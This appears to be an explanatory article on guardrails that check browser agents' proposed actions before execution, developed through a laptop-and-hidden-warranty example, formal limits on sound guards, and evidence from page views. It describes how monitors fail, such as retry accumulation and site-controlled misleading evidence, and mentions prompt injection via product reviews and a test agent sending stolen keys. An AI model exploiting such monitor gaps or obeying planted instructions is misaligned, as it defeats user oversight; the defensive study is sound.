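# Guardrails for computer-use agents that see only the browser

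## What the guardrail is, where it sits and what it may see

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through the interface made for people, reading the screen and responding with clicks and keystrokes. Much of this work happens in a web browser, where an agent can search for a product, fill out a form or pay for an order on a site whose owner has made no arrangements for agents. A guardrail is a separate program that checks each action before it reaches the site. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of guardrails, describes them as monitors that inspect a proposed action and can block it, rewrite it or escalate it for review.

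Browser agents came into wide use in 2026. By October, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse, Meta's personal agent, and about a quarter of them use it on any given day, according to Mark Zuckerberg in KSAT's *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026). Muse can fill out forms and pay, and it asks for approval before making a purchase, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). In December, Google opened auto browse, a similar Chrome feature, to subscribers of its cheaper AI Plus plan in the US and India, according to *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* (McNeal, 2026). Buying is still a small part of what agents do. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in October, on sites protected by the security firm HUMAN Security, 85% of agent requests went to product and search pages and 1.9% reached checkout,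 by the firm's own figures.

### The loop and the checkpoint

A browser agent works in a loop, described in *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025). The agent gathers the content of the current page and sends it to a language model together with the user's task. The model replies with one instruction, such as to click the button labelled Continue. The agent carries it out, the page changes, and the next turn begins. This model-driven system, which pursues the task and proposes the actions, is the *base agent*.

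Yang, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Before Acting, Change the State*, write the proposal step as a policy π that takes the task *u*, the current observation *o* and the history *τ* of earlier steps, and yields a proposed action *a*. Executing *a* produces the next observation. The *guardrail* sits between proposal and execution. An action it blocks never reaches the site, so the task can continue. In *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for computer-use agents, a blocked proposal goes back to the base agent with a short explanation, and the agent proposes something else from the same state. Once an action has been executed, the agent no longer has that option. The user may be able to cancel a paid order, but usually cannot recall a message that someone has already read.

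Commercial products use the same arrangement. Meta's agent Muse suggests an action, and a separate component, Sentinel, allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). In Chrome, a second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each proposed action after planning is complete and can veto it, as Parker describes in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (2025).

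The guardrail is a separate component because an agent that misreads the screen will repeat the misreading when it reviews its own click. *Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) calls such self-policing circular and puts its check outside the agent. A separate component is not necessarily independent, though. Yang and colleagues' guardrail, Veer, runs on the same language model as the base agent it supervises, so the two may well miss some of the same problems.

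### The laptop and the warranty

Suppose a user tells an agent, "buy this laptop, spend at most $900". The agent finds the laptop for $829, puts it in the cart and proposes to click Checkout, which in this shop charges the stored card at once. The agent has to click Checkout to buy the laptop, but the shop added a two-year warranty for $49 when the laptop went into the cart, so the click will buy both. Yang and colleagues use the same situation, a valid Checkout click with an automatically added warranty, to motivate their work.

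The total is $878, so the order passes a budget check, but it is still not what the user asked for. *Authorisation* is what the user's own instruction permits, in this case one particular laptop at a price of up to $900. The limit does not permit spending the remaining $71 on something else. Page content can settle which product "this laptop" refers to, but it cannot add to the authorisation, so a banner recommending protection for every order does not authorise buying it. Yang and colleagues' Veer derives the authorisation from the instruction alone and keeps it fixed for the whole session.

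The *application state* is all the conditions, on the page and on the server, that determine what an action will do. It includes the contents of the cart, a ticked box, the delivery address and a consent that the user gave last month. The *consequence* of an action is what it brings about for the user, given the application state when the action takes effect. We can write this as *c* = *f*(*a*, *s*), where *c* is the consequence, *a* the action and *s* the application state. The same Checkout click has a different consequence depending on whether the state includes the warranty.

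Checkout is also a *commit action*, one that turns pending conditions into lasting effects, as Pay, Save and Accept do. Yang and colleagues do not count an effect as a consequence of an action if it still needs a separate later action. The user has not paid for the warranty while it is in the cart, so the purchase is not a consequence of an earlier click. In a shop where Checkout only opens a payment page, the commit action for the purchase would be the Pay button on that page.

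Harm can enter through either argument of *f*. It is *action-caused* when the click itself does not serve the task. The agent may order a different model for $1,099, or miss its target and hit the wrong button, or follow an instruction that a stranger planted in a product review (Shapira and colleagues demonstrated attacks of this last kind on four web agents). Harm is *state-caused* when the task does call for the action, but the state attaches an outcome that the user did not authorise. To tell them apart, keep the action and imagine the state put right. If Checkout would be fine with only the laptop in the cart, the trouble lies in the state. The same unwanted warranty can arrive by both routes:

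| Proposed click | Cart before the click | Consequence | Source of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Laptop, $829 | Laptop bought | None |
| Checkout | Laptop and warranty, $878 | Laptop and warranty bought | State |
| "Order with protection plan" | Laptop, $829 | Laptop and warranty bought | Action |

The distinction applies to the proposal under review, not the whole episode. If the agent itself ticked a warranty box two pages earlier, that tick was a wrong action, but the later click on Checkout is still a right action in a wrong state.

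State-caused harm can also occur without deception. The auto-added warranty is a *dark pattern*, an interface design that steers users towards outcomes they would not otherwise choose. But headphones that the user left in the cart last week would also inflate the order. A guardrail that checks only for deceptive designs would miss the headphones, while one that compares an action's consequence with what the user authorised has a chance of catching both.

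The right remedy also depends on what causes the harm. If the action itself is wrong, a veto blocks nothing the user wanted. But vetoing Checkout stops the purchase of the laptop as well as the warranty, whereas the agent can carry out the instruction by removing the warranty and then clicking Checkout. Yang and colleagues argue that earlier defences left this case unresolved because they concentrated on whether or how the agent should take its next action.

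### The inputs and the access condition

At the checkpoint, the guardrail receives the user's task, the current observation, the interaction history and the proposed action. It needs all four together. Liu and colleagues point out that a command such as a click at coordinates (450, 320) has no meaning without the screenshot, and even a click on a button labelled Checkout doesn't show what is in the cart. The history matters because a fact on one page may be missing from the next. For example, the cart may list the warranty by name, while the payment page gives only a total.

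An *observation* is everything the guardrail can read at one moment. It includes the screenshot, the page's address, the page structure (the tree of elements the browser uses to draw the page) and the accessibility tree, a simplified description of the page's controls that browsers provide for screen readers. Veer records details of each control, such as its text, role, value and whether it is checked or selected, which can reveal a pre-ticked box. No single source is complete. Shapira and colleagues note that an agent that reads only the page structure may fail to understand content that exists as an image. One example would be a warranty notice inside a promotional picture.

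Yang and colleagues limit the guardrail's actions on the website to those the base agent could take in the browser. The guardrail has "no privileged access to source code, backend logic, or internal application state". It has to infer the relevant state from what it can observe on the web, and it receives "neither a clean counterpart of the interface nor an explicit dark-pattern label".

The word "privileged" matters because a browser does download some code, namely the markup and scripts that draw the page, and the resulting page structure is part of the observation. But the program that finally decides what an order contains and what it costs normally runs on the shop's server, and the browser receives only its output. The condition also allows the guardrail to investigate by opening the cart, scrolling down or going back to the product page, because the base agent could do these things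 too.

The clean counterpart and the label are available only in a laboratory. Someone who builds a test shop can generate the checkout page with and without the added warranty, compare the two, and record which trick each page contains. A visitor to a real shop sees only one version, and it has no label. Yang and colleagues therefore did not give Veer the benchmark's dark-pattern labels, the backend state, or the evaluator's verdict on whether the task had succeeded during each run.

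On other people's websites, a guardrail that sees only the browser is in the same position as an ordinary customer. The maker of a general-purpose agent has no contract with most of the shops its users visit, and a shop has little reason to open its order database to a stranger's software. Some site owners do not want agents at all. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* reports that the restaurant-booking platform Resy is among those that have told customers not to use them. A guardrail that needed each site's cooperation would be of no use on such sites.

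When a business deploys the agent on its own systems, the guardrail can use more than the page. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a guardrail for agents that modify orders, issue refunds or change accounts by calling software tools directly. Whether such a call is allowed may depend on the backend state, and the guardrail grounds the proposed call in trusted evidence before it applies the policy. If the laptop shop ran a guardrail like this on its own agent, it could check the order record for a warranty, whereas the buyer's guardrail has to work from the page.

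Some guardrails receive even less information than the condition allows. Parker explains that Chrome's User Alignment Critic receives only metadata about the proposed action and no unfiltered web content, so that a malicious page cannot poison it directly. As a result, the critic cannot distinguish Checkout with the warranty from Checkout without it unless the metadata include the contents of the cart. Chrome's agent also tries to pause before a purchase and either get the user's permission or leave the last step to the user, but the user may not notice a $49 line in the order.

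### What the page leaves out

*Hidden state* is the part of the application state that the current observation does not show. Some of it is only temporarily out of view. For example, if the payment page shows only a total, returning to the cart shows the warranty again. Other parts may never appear in the browser, such as a server rule that will turn a free trial into a paid plan. Yang and colleagues exclude effects from Veer's scope if they depend entirely on such server-side state and there is no observable evidence of it.

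The amount of hidden state depends partly on where the agent runs. Shapira and colleagues distinguish agents that run as extensions in the user's own browser, where the user is already logged in to sites, from agents that start in a fresh local browser or on a remote machine, generally without the user's cookies and saved logins. An extension may therefore act in an account that already has a stored card, consent given earlier and a half-filled cart. The other agents start without this account history but are exposed to it once the user signs in to the shop.

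The guardrail may also have *stale evidence*, an observation that was correct when made but may no longer describe the application. For example, the guardrail may read the cart when it holds only the laptop, and the warranty may be added a second later, before the click. *Secure-CUA* (2026), a system that limits the influence of untrusted content on computer-use agents, compares the live page with the earlier observation just before it dispatches an action, and does not execute the action if it detects a change. This check would miss a change that exists only in the server's records.

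A *read-back* is a check of the application after an action to see what the action did. In the example, the guardrail could open the order confirmation and see whether it lists one item or two. The guardrail cannot always find out what an action did. When an action may have taken partial effect, *Secure-CUA* gives a fixed warning that it could not confirm the result.

The main test measure is *safe task completion*, the share of test episodes in which the task succeeds and none of the harmful outcomes under test occurs. Yang and colleagues set *T* = 1 if the task succeeds and *D* = 1 if at least one of those outcomes occurs, then average *T* × (1 − *D*) over all episodes. An order for the laptop alone scores 1, while an order with the warranty or a blocked purchase scores 0, so a guardrail cannot do well by refusing everything. If the test checks only for warranties, the score does not drop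 when the agent also subscribes the user to a newsletter.

Some gaps in the evidence remain however well the guardrail reads the browser. Suppose two customers of the same shop have accounts that look identical in the browser, each with only an $829 laptop in the cart. Clicking Checkout buys the laptop for both, but for the second customer it also starts a paid membership, because of a consent stored on the server long ago, which no page displays. These are *indistinguishable states*, application states that give the guardrail exactly the same observations. A *sound guardrail* never releases an action that is unacceptable in the actual state. It would have to stop the second customer's click, even though nothing in the browser shows which customer it is dealing with.

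## What no guardrail can decide from the page alone

The two customers' accounts look identical in the browser, so a guardrail receives the same input for both and has to give the same verdict. A larger model or more reasoning time would not help, because the input does not include the stored consent that differs between them.

*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026), a formal account of when an AI system may rely on a message and act on it, sets out the best that a guardrail can do under this constraint. In its running example, an app is helping a user called Oma renew her passport and is about to mark her draft as ready. Oma may have just made an unrecorded edit to the form, in which case the earlier checks concern a draft that no longer exists. The service the app consults returns the same message either way, so the app must accept in both cases or reject in both, and "more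 computation over the unchanged trace cannot reveal the unrecorded edit".

### The most permissive sound guard

We hold the user's task, the interaction history and the proposed action fixed, and let *R* be the set of states the application might be in. For each state *s* in *R*, obs(*s*) is the observation it produces, and *A*(*s*) is true if the action is acceptable in *s*. For Alglave and Cousot, an acceptable action passes several checks, including current evidence, authority and a permitted effect. For the shopping agent, we can take "acceptable" to mean that the action's consequence includes nothing the user hasn't authorised. A *guard* is a rule that maps each observation to a verdict, either release or refuse.

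Now define a particular guard, *G*:

*G* releases the action on observation *o* exactly when *A*(*s*) is true for every *s* in *R* with obs(*s*) = *o*.

*G* is sound because it releases the action only if the action is acceptable in every state of *R* that produces the current observation, and the actual state *s* is one of those states.

No sound guard releases more than *G* does. Suppose another sound guard releases the action on observation *o*. Its decision depends only on *o*, so it releases the action in every state that produces *o*. Because the guard is sound, the action must be acceptable in all of those states, which is the condition under which *G* releases it.

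*G* may still refuse acceptable actions. An exact guard, one that releases every acceptable action and nothing else, exists if and only if no two states in *R* produce the same observation and differ in *A*. If such a pair exists, every guard gets one of the two states wrong. Otherwise, all states in *R* that produce the same observation have the same correct verdict, and *G* gives it.

When *R* is a finite list, a program can compute *G* by grouping the states by observation and releasing the action only for groups in which it is acceptable in every state. If no listed state produces a certain observation, the condition holds vacuously and *G* releases the action. This is harmless as long as *R* covers every state that can occur. But a shop may redesign its checkout page so that it matches nothing on the list, and a practical guardrail should then refuse the action. Refusing in such cases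 doesn't change the guardrail's decisions in the states that the list covers.

### The laptop in three states

Let *R* contain three states of the laptop shop, with Checkout as the proposed action.

| State | Cart in the browser | Undisclosed on the server | Checkout acceptable? | Verdict of *G* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Laptop, $829 | Nothing | Yes | Refuse |
| 2 | Laptop and warranty, $878 | Nothing | No | Refuse |
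| 3 | Laptop, $829 | Paid membership that starts at Checkout | No | Refuse |

In state 2 the warranty is visible, so the refusal is easy to justify. In state 1, *G* blocks a correct purchase, because it cannot allow the clean cart there without also allowing it in state 3. If the agent removes the warranty in state 2, *G* still blocks the purchase, because the corrected cart looks the same as the cart in states 1 and 3.

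The guardrail could allow the purchase in two cases. If someone has a good argument that this shop never enrols customers silently, *R* shrinks to states 1 and 2, and *G* releases the clean cart. If the guardrail finds another observation that differs between states 1 and 3, such as an account page that lists pending memberships, *G* can then release Checkout in state 1 and refuse it in state 3.

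Adding state 3 to a list that held only states 1 and 2 stops *G* from releasing an action it released before. When some listed state already produces an observation, adding another state can never lead *G* to release more actions on that observation, because *G* requires an action to be acceptable in every matching state. Mistakes in drawing up *R* are therefore not equally serious. Including a state that never occurs may block some good purchases, whereas leaving out a state that does occur may let a bad one through.

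### Reasons for a refusal

The explanation that goes back to the base agent with a blocked proposal should be true. Alglave and Cousot prove that a guard relying on the observation alone can soundly report a reason only if that reason holds in every state of *R* that produces the observation.

With the clean cart, checkout would start a paid membership in state 3 but not in state 1. Even the claim that the click is unacceptable is false in state 1. The guardrail can withhold permission and report that it could not rule out a hidden enrolment, but it has no grounds for reporting a fault in the order.

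Sometimes refusal is right in every state that fits the page, but the page doesn't show the specific reason. Suppose a payment page shows only a total of $878, which is $49 more than the price of the laptop the user wanted. The extra $49 can only be for a warranty or express delivery, and the user wanted neither. The guardrail can correctly report that the total is $49 above the laptop's price. If it guesses that the shop added a warranty, it may be wrong, and the base agent may look for an item that isn't there.

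### Chance and partial evidence

The argument so far assumes that a guardrail always gives the same verdict on the same input, and that the hidden fact leaves no trace. A theoretical paper on checking the proposals of learned controllers, *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026), drops both assumptions.

Let β be the probability that the guardrail refuses Checkout in state 1, and α the probability that it releases Checkout in state 3. Let δ be the total variation distance between the inputs that the guardrail receives in the two states, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two states give to any one event. It is 0 if the inputs follow the same distribution and 1 if the guardrail can always tell them apart. Then

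α + β + δ ≥ 1.

The release of Checkout is an event with probability 1 − β in state 1 and α in state 3. These probabilities can differ by at most δ, so 1 − β ≤ α + δ.

If the browser contains no trace of the enrolment, δ is 0. A guardrail that lets through 95% of purchases in state 1 then lets through at least 95% of those in state 3. Choosing at random doesn't help, because it lowers one error rate only by raising the other. If the shop shows a small notice to 30% of the enrolled customers and to nobody else, δ is 0.3, and a guardrail that refuses 5% of the clean purchases still lets through at least 65% of the hidden enrolments.

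The guardrail may also choose what to look at next based on what it has found. Wan and colleagues allow for this by defining δ as the best separation that any permitted way of probing can achieve. If δ is 0, no amount of further looking helps. They don't claim to be the first to show this for the zero case, since control theorists established in the 1980s that a supervisor cannot meet conflicting demands in situations it cannot tell apart.

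### Finding enough observations

If more pages are available, the guardrail must choose which to open. Alglave and Cousot pair each state in which the action is acceptable with each state in which it is not. A set of observations is sufficient for an exact guard if and only if at least one observation differs between the two states in every pair. In the passport example, the only pair is the unedited draft and the edited one. The readiness service returns the same message for both, but a second service that watches for edits does not, so the second service is enough for this step.

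A program can quickly check whether a given set of observations is sufficient, since it needs at most one comparison for each pair and each observation. Finding the smallest sufficient set is hard. On explicit finite tables, it is NP-complete to decide whether some set of at most *k* observations is sufficient. Nobody knows a method that does this quickly in every case, and such a method would also lead to fast solutions for many other famously hard problems.

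The proof starts from one of those problems, Set Cover, which asks whether *k* subsets from a given collection can cover every item in a set. Each item becomes an acceptable state, and a single unacceptable state is added. Each subset becomes a yes-or-no observation that gives "yes" in the states of the items it contains and "no" in all other states, including the unacceptable one. An observation then separates an item's state from the unacceptable one exactly when its subset contains that item. So *k* observations are enough exactly when *k* subsets cover every item.

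This hardness matters little for a single checkout. If there are ten pages worth opening, a program can try all 1,024 combinations. It is much harder to obtain the table the theorem assumes, which lists every possible state with its correct verdict and every observation. Someone who builds a test shop can write this table, but a guardrail on a stranger's website doesn't have one.

Alglave and Cousot's software trial also used cases they had constructed. Their checker exported a confirmed passport draft and blocked one that had changed after confirmation. The trial used no live model, so it shows that the checks run as specified, but not how often a deployed guardrail would make mistakes.

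### Four kinds of hidden fact

How often a guardrail runs into this limit depends on where the missing facts are.

Some of the facts a guardrail needs are *shown elsewhere on the site*, such as a membership listed in the account settings but not in the cart. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes on monitoring systems while they run, points out that observation is the only way to resolve uncertainty about a black-box system. Here the guardrail can still observe more. When Yang and colleagues' Veer cannot tell whether a consequence is authorised, it gathers a limited amount of evidence on the open points and assesses the same action again. If it still cannot decide, it stops without releasing the action.

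Other facts, such as a box that the site ticked two pages ago, were *shown earlier* but are no longer in view. The guardrail can use them only if it kept a record. Yang and colleagues tested the value of this record by removing it from Veer on 88 test configurations, each containing one dark pattern. Safe task completion fell from 85.2% to 77.3%, a loss of seven configurations. Runs that completed the task but also produced an unwanted outcome rose from one to three, and runs that failed without such an outcome rose from nine to 15. The counts are small, but the record seems to both prevent harm and help the agent finish.

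What goes into the record also matters. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that predict the results of actions, notes that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in something a safe choice depends on. For example, a summary that keeps the product and the price but drops the ticked box would be enough to complete the purchase but not to check it.

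A third group is *inferable from how such sites usually work*. If a page offers a free month and asks for a card number, a paid plan probably starts when the month ends, even if the page doesn't mention it. Such general knowledge is not an observation of the site, so it cannot distinguish two states that look alike, but it can change which states belong in *R*. Adding a state, such as the paid plan, can only remove releases. Leaving a state out, on the assumption that shops like this one do not enrol customers silently, makes soundness depend on whether that assumption holds for this shop.

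Finally, some facts are *never shown before commitment*, like the membership in state 3. Yang and colleagues leave these facts outside Veer's scope, which covers only consequences "whose relevant pre-commit state has an observable Web manifestation". In state 3, Veer would have only a clean cart to assess and would presumably release the click.

Whether and where a fact appears depends on the shop. One shop may list a customer's membership under account settings, another may mention it once in a banner, and a third may not display it at all. The guardrail often cannot determine which kind of shop it is on. If it searches the account pages and finds no membership, the customer may not have one, or the shop may not show it.

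### Would a sound guardrail block everything?

For any page, we can imagine a server that causes serious harm at the next click. If *R* contains every imaginable server, each observation matches at least one state in which the action is unacceptable. *G* then refuses every action, including a click on a product photo, which makes it sound but useless.

This is a fair criticism of that choice of *R*, but soundness doesn't require that choice. Alglave and Cousot define soundness relative to a supplied set of states, *R*. The set must include every state that can occur with the given history and proposed action, but it need not include every state that someone can imagine. The guarantee is therefore that no unacceptable action gets through if the actual state is in *R*.

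Wan and colleagues describe three ways to proceed when states that look the same require different decisions. The designer can show in advance that the dangerous state cannot arise. The system can restrict itself to actions that are acceptable in every state it has not ruled out. If no such action is left, it can switch to a fallback that has been separately shown to be safe.

In the laptop example, an agent restricted to actions that are acceptable in both state 1 and state 3 can still compare models, open the cart and read the shop's terms. Only the commit action has to wait. The closest thing to a fallback is to leave the order unplaced and hand it over to the user, who may remember the old consent even though no page shows it. A sound guardrail would therefore still stop the agent at the step that completes the task.

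To get past that step, someone has to argue that state 3 can be left out. A company that runs an agent on its own shop can inspect the code behind Checkout. For a stranger's shop, the argument has to rest on evidence such as consumer law, the published terms or earlier orders, none of which proves what the server will do next time. Yang and colleagues place hidden server effects outside Veer's scope, which in effect leaves state 3 out of *R*, although they do not claim that shops with such effects don't exist. The reply to the objection is logically sound, but on most third-party sites the case for *R* will be a judgement about what is likely.

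In a guardrail built like *G*, better evidence excludes more states, which leads to more releases under the same guarantee. Wan and colleagues make the same point about their own architecture. They also note that an operator willing to accept a limited risk has options beyond their three, such as comparing the expected losses from releasing and refusing. A site could also supply a proof-carrying contract, a checkable statement of what the click will do, which would give a firmer reason for excluding state 3.

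### When the evidence is there and the verdict is wrong

*G* also assumes that someone can evaluate *A* correctly in each state. *What Can Be Enforced?* recounts that enforcement theory began with a similar idealisation. Schneider's *Enforceable security policies* (2000) studied monitors that stop a program before it breaks a rule. Such monitors can enforce only *safety properties*, rules whose violations always become definite after a finite number of steps, such as "never spend more than $900". Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) showed that edit automata, monitors that can also hold actions back and insert them later, can enforce more.

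A guardrail that must decide before each irreversible action is weaker than an edit automaton. *What Can Be Enforced?* uses the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. An edit automaton can hold the payment back until the confirmation comes. The guardrail must either release the payment, which it cannot retract if no confirmation follows, or block it, which interferes with runs in which the confirmation would have followed. On a real website, holding the payment back would not help either, because the shop normally sends the confirmation only after the payment.

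The theory is more encouraging for safety properties. The paper assumes that the guardrail receives correct answers to a fixed set of questions about each action. A deterministic guardrail can then enforce a rule without disturbing compliant runs if and only if the rule is a safety property that some run can satisfy and the guardrail's memory can track whether the run still complies. Alglave and Cousot add that, under policies like theirs, which govern only the system's own actions, every breach first appears at a step the system controls. For example, the guardrail cannot stop the shop from adding a warranty, but it can stop Checkout, the step at which the warranty would become a purchase.

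In practice, some of the answers come from a fallible judge. *What Can Be Enforced?* gives the example of an assistant that sends emails and transfers money. A program can enforce a daily transfer limit with arithmetic and check for revoked access by looking at a record. But a rule against emailing personal information to unapproved recipients depends on a vague predicate, whether a text contains personal information. Similarly, in the laptop shop, a program can compare a total with $900, but deciding whether a $12 "setup bundle" counts as part of "this laptop" takes judgement. A language model may get this wrong even when it can see every line of the cart.

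For a single decision with fixed information, the paper identifies the best achievable trade-off between missing a violation and blocking a compliant action. Each tolerated miss rate has a lowest possible rate of false blocks. A guardrail achieves it by comparing how probable the evidence is if the action violates the rule with how probable it is if the action complies. No other decision rule, ensemble or wrapper that uses the same information can do better. More information may improve the trade-off, but it doesn't always.

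The page contains nothing that distinguishes state 1 from state 3, so any model's two error rates add up to at least 1. With the setup bundle, the page may contain everything needed, and the errors come from the model. A second model that reads the same cart might correct the mistake about the bundle, but it could not discover the membership. On a test with equal numbers of clean carts and hidden enrolments, every browser-only guardrail's expected accuracy is therefore at most 50%.

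Errors of judgement can also build up over a run. Wan and colleagues consider a check that has a 5% chance of wrongly admitting each bad proposal. If the agent keeps trying and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 40% after ten attempts and 92% after 50. If the check makes the same error every time, further attempts don't raise the chance. A guardrail that sends refused proposals back to the base agent, as in *OSGuard*, lets the agent try again.

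Wan and colleagues propose first determining a set of acceptable actions, then bounding the probability that the set contains any bad action. The bound holds whichever action the agent picks and however often it tries. It would no longer hold if a rule waived the check when the agent reported high confidence, since an agent could always report that.

*What Can Be Enforced?* likewise limits its trade-off to decisions that do not affect later ones. Once a block changes what the agent proposes next, error rates measured on fixed examples may not predict how whole runs will turn out. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring complete runs, but their scores do not separate errors Veer made because it lacked the relevant fact from errors it made despite having it.

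## Collecting evidence about the application and keeping it current

Some facts never reach the browser, so no guardrail can recover them from the page. A guardrail can also miss a fact the browser did show, because it read the wrong part of the page or didn't keep what it read earlier. In the laptop shop, the $49 warranty might appear as a line in the cart, a ticked box or a sentence inside a banner image, and it may be out of view by the time the agent proposes Checkout.

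### Four views of one page

A *screenshot* shows the page as a person sees it, including text inside pictures and the colours, sizes and positions that indicate which price belongs to which product. It usually covers only what is inside the browser window, so it misses a warranty line further down or terms behind an unopened link. Because it contains only pixels, a model has to infer whether a grey switch is off or a faint mark is a tick.

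The *page structure* covers the whole page, including the parts outside the window, and can contain things that no visitor sees. For example, a web form may have a hidden field that sets the warranty option to "yes". The browser sends this value to the server with the visible ones, but no screenshot will show it. The structure also contains closed menus and dialogs, so a guardrail that reads everything may react to an offer the customer will never get. The structure usually records a picture as a reference to an image file, without the words in the picture.

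The browser derives the *accessibility tree* from the page structure. The tree lists each control with its role, name and state, such as a checkbox named "Two-year protection" that is checked. This makes the tree shorter and easier to interpret than the full structure, but it leaves out most of the layout. Text inside an image appears only if the site's developer wrote a description. A developer can also hide an element from the tree while leaving it visible on the screen.

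The *address* identifies the site and often the product or the step in the order. It reveals little about the application state, since many shops update the cart without changing the address. It is useful mainly because the browser itself reports the domain name, which the site cannot simply rewrite. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) tested guardrails small enough to run on a phone against phishing sites that copy the layout, branding and form fields of a real service. If the copy is good, the other three views may match the real site, and the domain name is then the clearest sign that the site is fake.

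### When the views disagree

If the laptop shop puts its warranty notice inside an image that has no text description, the notice appears in the screenshot but not in the accessibility tree or the page structure.

Yang and colleagues ran some tests relevant to this kind of problem on TrickyArena, a set of simulated websites with dark patterns. It includes a premium membership offer and eight variants with changed code or appearance. With the original offer, none of the four unprotected runs ended in the unwanted outcome. With a variant labelled "Code Change Images", three of four unprotected runs did, as did one of four runs protected by Veer. But with a variant that combined image changes with the removal of accessibility attributes, none of the unprotected runs did. With only four runs per variant, the differences may be due to chance, so these results don't isolate the effect of putting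 content into images.

A switch can also look off when it is on. Style rules set its colours, but the value sent to the server often comes from an ordinary checkbox underneath. If the style rules draw a checked box as a grey switch, the warranty looks off in the screenshot, but the accessibility tree correctly shows it as on, which is the value the shop will receive.

The accessibility tree is sometimes less accurate than the screenshot. When a developer builds a switch from scratch, the browser can't detect its state, so the developer has to supply it through an attribute called aria-checked. If the developer's script doesn't update the attribute when the switch moves to "on", the tree still lists the switch as "off", while the screenshot shows it correctly.

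Veer stores a control's checked state and its aria-checked attribute as separate fields. It can also request a screenshot to recheck a point visually. If the fields conflict, a guardrail can treat the setting as unresolved and look for other evidence, such as whether the cart total changes when the switch moves.

A screenshot may not show which element a click will hit. A page can place a transparent element over a button, so that the button is visible but the click lands on the element above it. To predict what the click will do, the guardrail has to check which element is topmost where the click will land.

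### Checking the target and the stated reason

Liu and colleagues built a guardrail that checks each click using the screenshot, the click's coordinates and the agent's written explanation of its reasoning. One channel examines the small part of the screenshot around the click, and the other examines the explanation.

Both channels compare their input with examples prepared for the deployment. The image channel has pictures of restricted and permitted controls. The text channel has short descriptions of dangerous actions, such as deleting all files, and of safe ones, such as saving a document. An embedding model turns each input into a list of 384 numbers, so that similar inputs get similar lists. The guardrail blocks the click if the closest example in either channel is a restricted one.

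The two channels catch different mistakes. To test the image channel, Liu and colleagues took 260 screenshots from 26 professional programs and simulated one correct click and three misses on each. The image channel caught 83.1% of the misses and allowed 88.8% of the correct clicks. When the text channel could also veto clicks, the guardrail caught 87.4% of the misses and still allowed 88.8% of the correct clicks.

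The image channel can't help with a button like Send, which looks the same whether the message is harmless or not. In 20 scenarios with such neutral buttons, it caught none of the dangerous clicks, while the text channel caught them all without blocking a safe one. But the agent's explanations in these scenarios made the purpose plain. One described sending stolen access keys, and its harmless counterpart described sending a weekly status report. The text channel can therefore recognise a dangerous purpose that the agent states, but these scenarios didn't test whether it would notice one that the agent leaves out.

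A smaller test used 13 scenarios from OS-Harm, a benchmark of harmful behaviour by computer-use agents. The guardrail blocked all seven harmful actions and allowed four of the six safe ones. Liu and colleagues judged that only one of the seven blocks detected a real mismatch, in which the agent meant to cancel a software update but was about to click "Install Now". In the other six, the guardrail blocked the click because the button looked dangerous, but the harm came from something else, such as which file the agent had attached.

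The prepared examples also need care, because adding more can make the guardrail block safe actions. When an earlier method compared inputs with the average of the examples, increasing the number of text descriptions from 20 to 40 cut the number of safe actions allowed from three of six to one. The new descriptions overlapped in meaning with the old ones and moved harmless actions closer to the dangerous group.

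The dual-channel method is fast, at about 14 milliseconds per click on a data-centre graphics processor, and is suited to catching harm caused by a wrong click. It would not stop the purchase of the warranty, because neither channel examines the cart. The part of the screenshot around the click shows an ordinary Checkout button, and the agent truthfully explains that it is buying the laptop the user asked for.

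The agent's explanation of a click is also weaker evidence than the page, because it comes from the system under review. If the agent misread the price, its explanation will repeat the mistake, so the guardrail still has to check the explanation against the site.

### The site writes the evidence

Apart from the domain name, nearly everything in the four views comes from the site or its scripts. The site controls both a button's label and what clicking it does, so a button labelled "Continue" can place an order. A developer can create a misleading page like this through carelessness as well as dishonesty.

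Comparing several views of a page works best against mistakes and partial deceptions. A shop that hides a notice from the accessibility tree may still show it in the screenshot. But if the shop's text, page structure and accessibility labels all state that the warranty is free, comparing them won't reveal a charge. The guardrail would need evidence that the shop doesn't control, such as the terms on the warranty provider's site.

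A server can also send different pages to different visitors. Shops already vary their pages by country, device or login, and a site that recognises an agent could use the same technique to show it a different page from the one its user would see. A guardrail in the agent's browser would then have accurate evidence of what the agent received, but not of what the user would have seen. It can reduce this risk by reading the page in the same session as the order, because a separate visit may produce a different price or cart.

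The site's control over the evidence is a bigger problem when the evidence includes instructions. A product review may contain an instruction to buy a more expensive product, and a guardrail model that reads the whole page will read that instruction too. Chrome's critic avoids this by not reading the page's content, while Veer reads the page but doesn't treat anything on it as permission.

A developer can also keep the page away from the component that plans the task. One model writes the whole plan from the user's request, with a branch for each anticipated situation, before anything reads the site. Other components read the screen only to supply facts the plan needs, such as whether the cart contains more than one item. A product review can't add a step to the plan because the plan is already complete.

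The site still supplies the answers, so a misleading page can steer the agent into a branch that the plan allows but the real situation doesn't call for. The agent also loses much of its ability to adapt, because the plan is written without access to the laptop shop's pages. If the plan has no branch for extra items such as the warranty, the agent must either stop or continue with the warranty in the cart.

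### From observations to an estimate of the state

At any moment, the guardrail sees one page, but the consequence of a click may depend on several earlier ones. Yang and colleagues write Veer's estimate of the application state as

*S* = *G*(*o*, *L*),

where *o* is the current observation, *L* is the evidence that Veer has kept from earlier steps and *G* is the procedure that combines them. *G* is an ordinary program that assembles and filters the evidence, so Veer doesn't ask a language model to write a fresh description of the whole state at each step.

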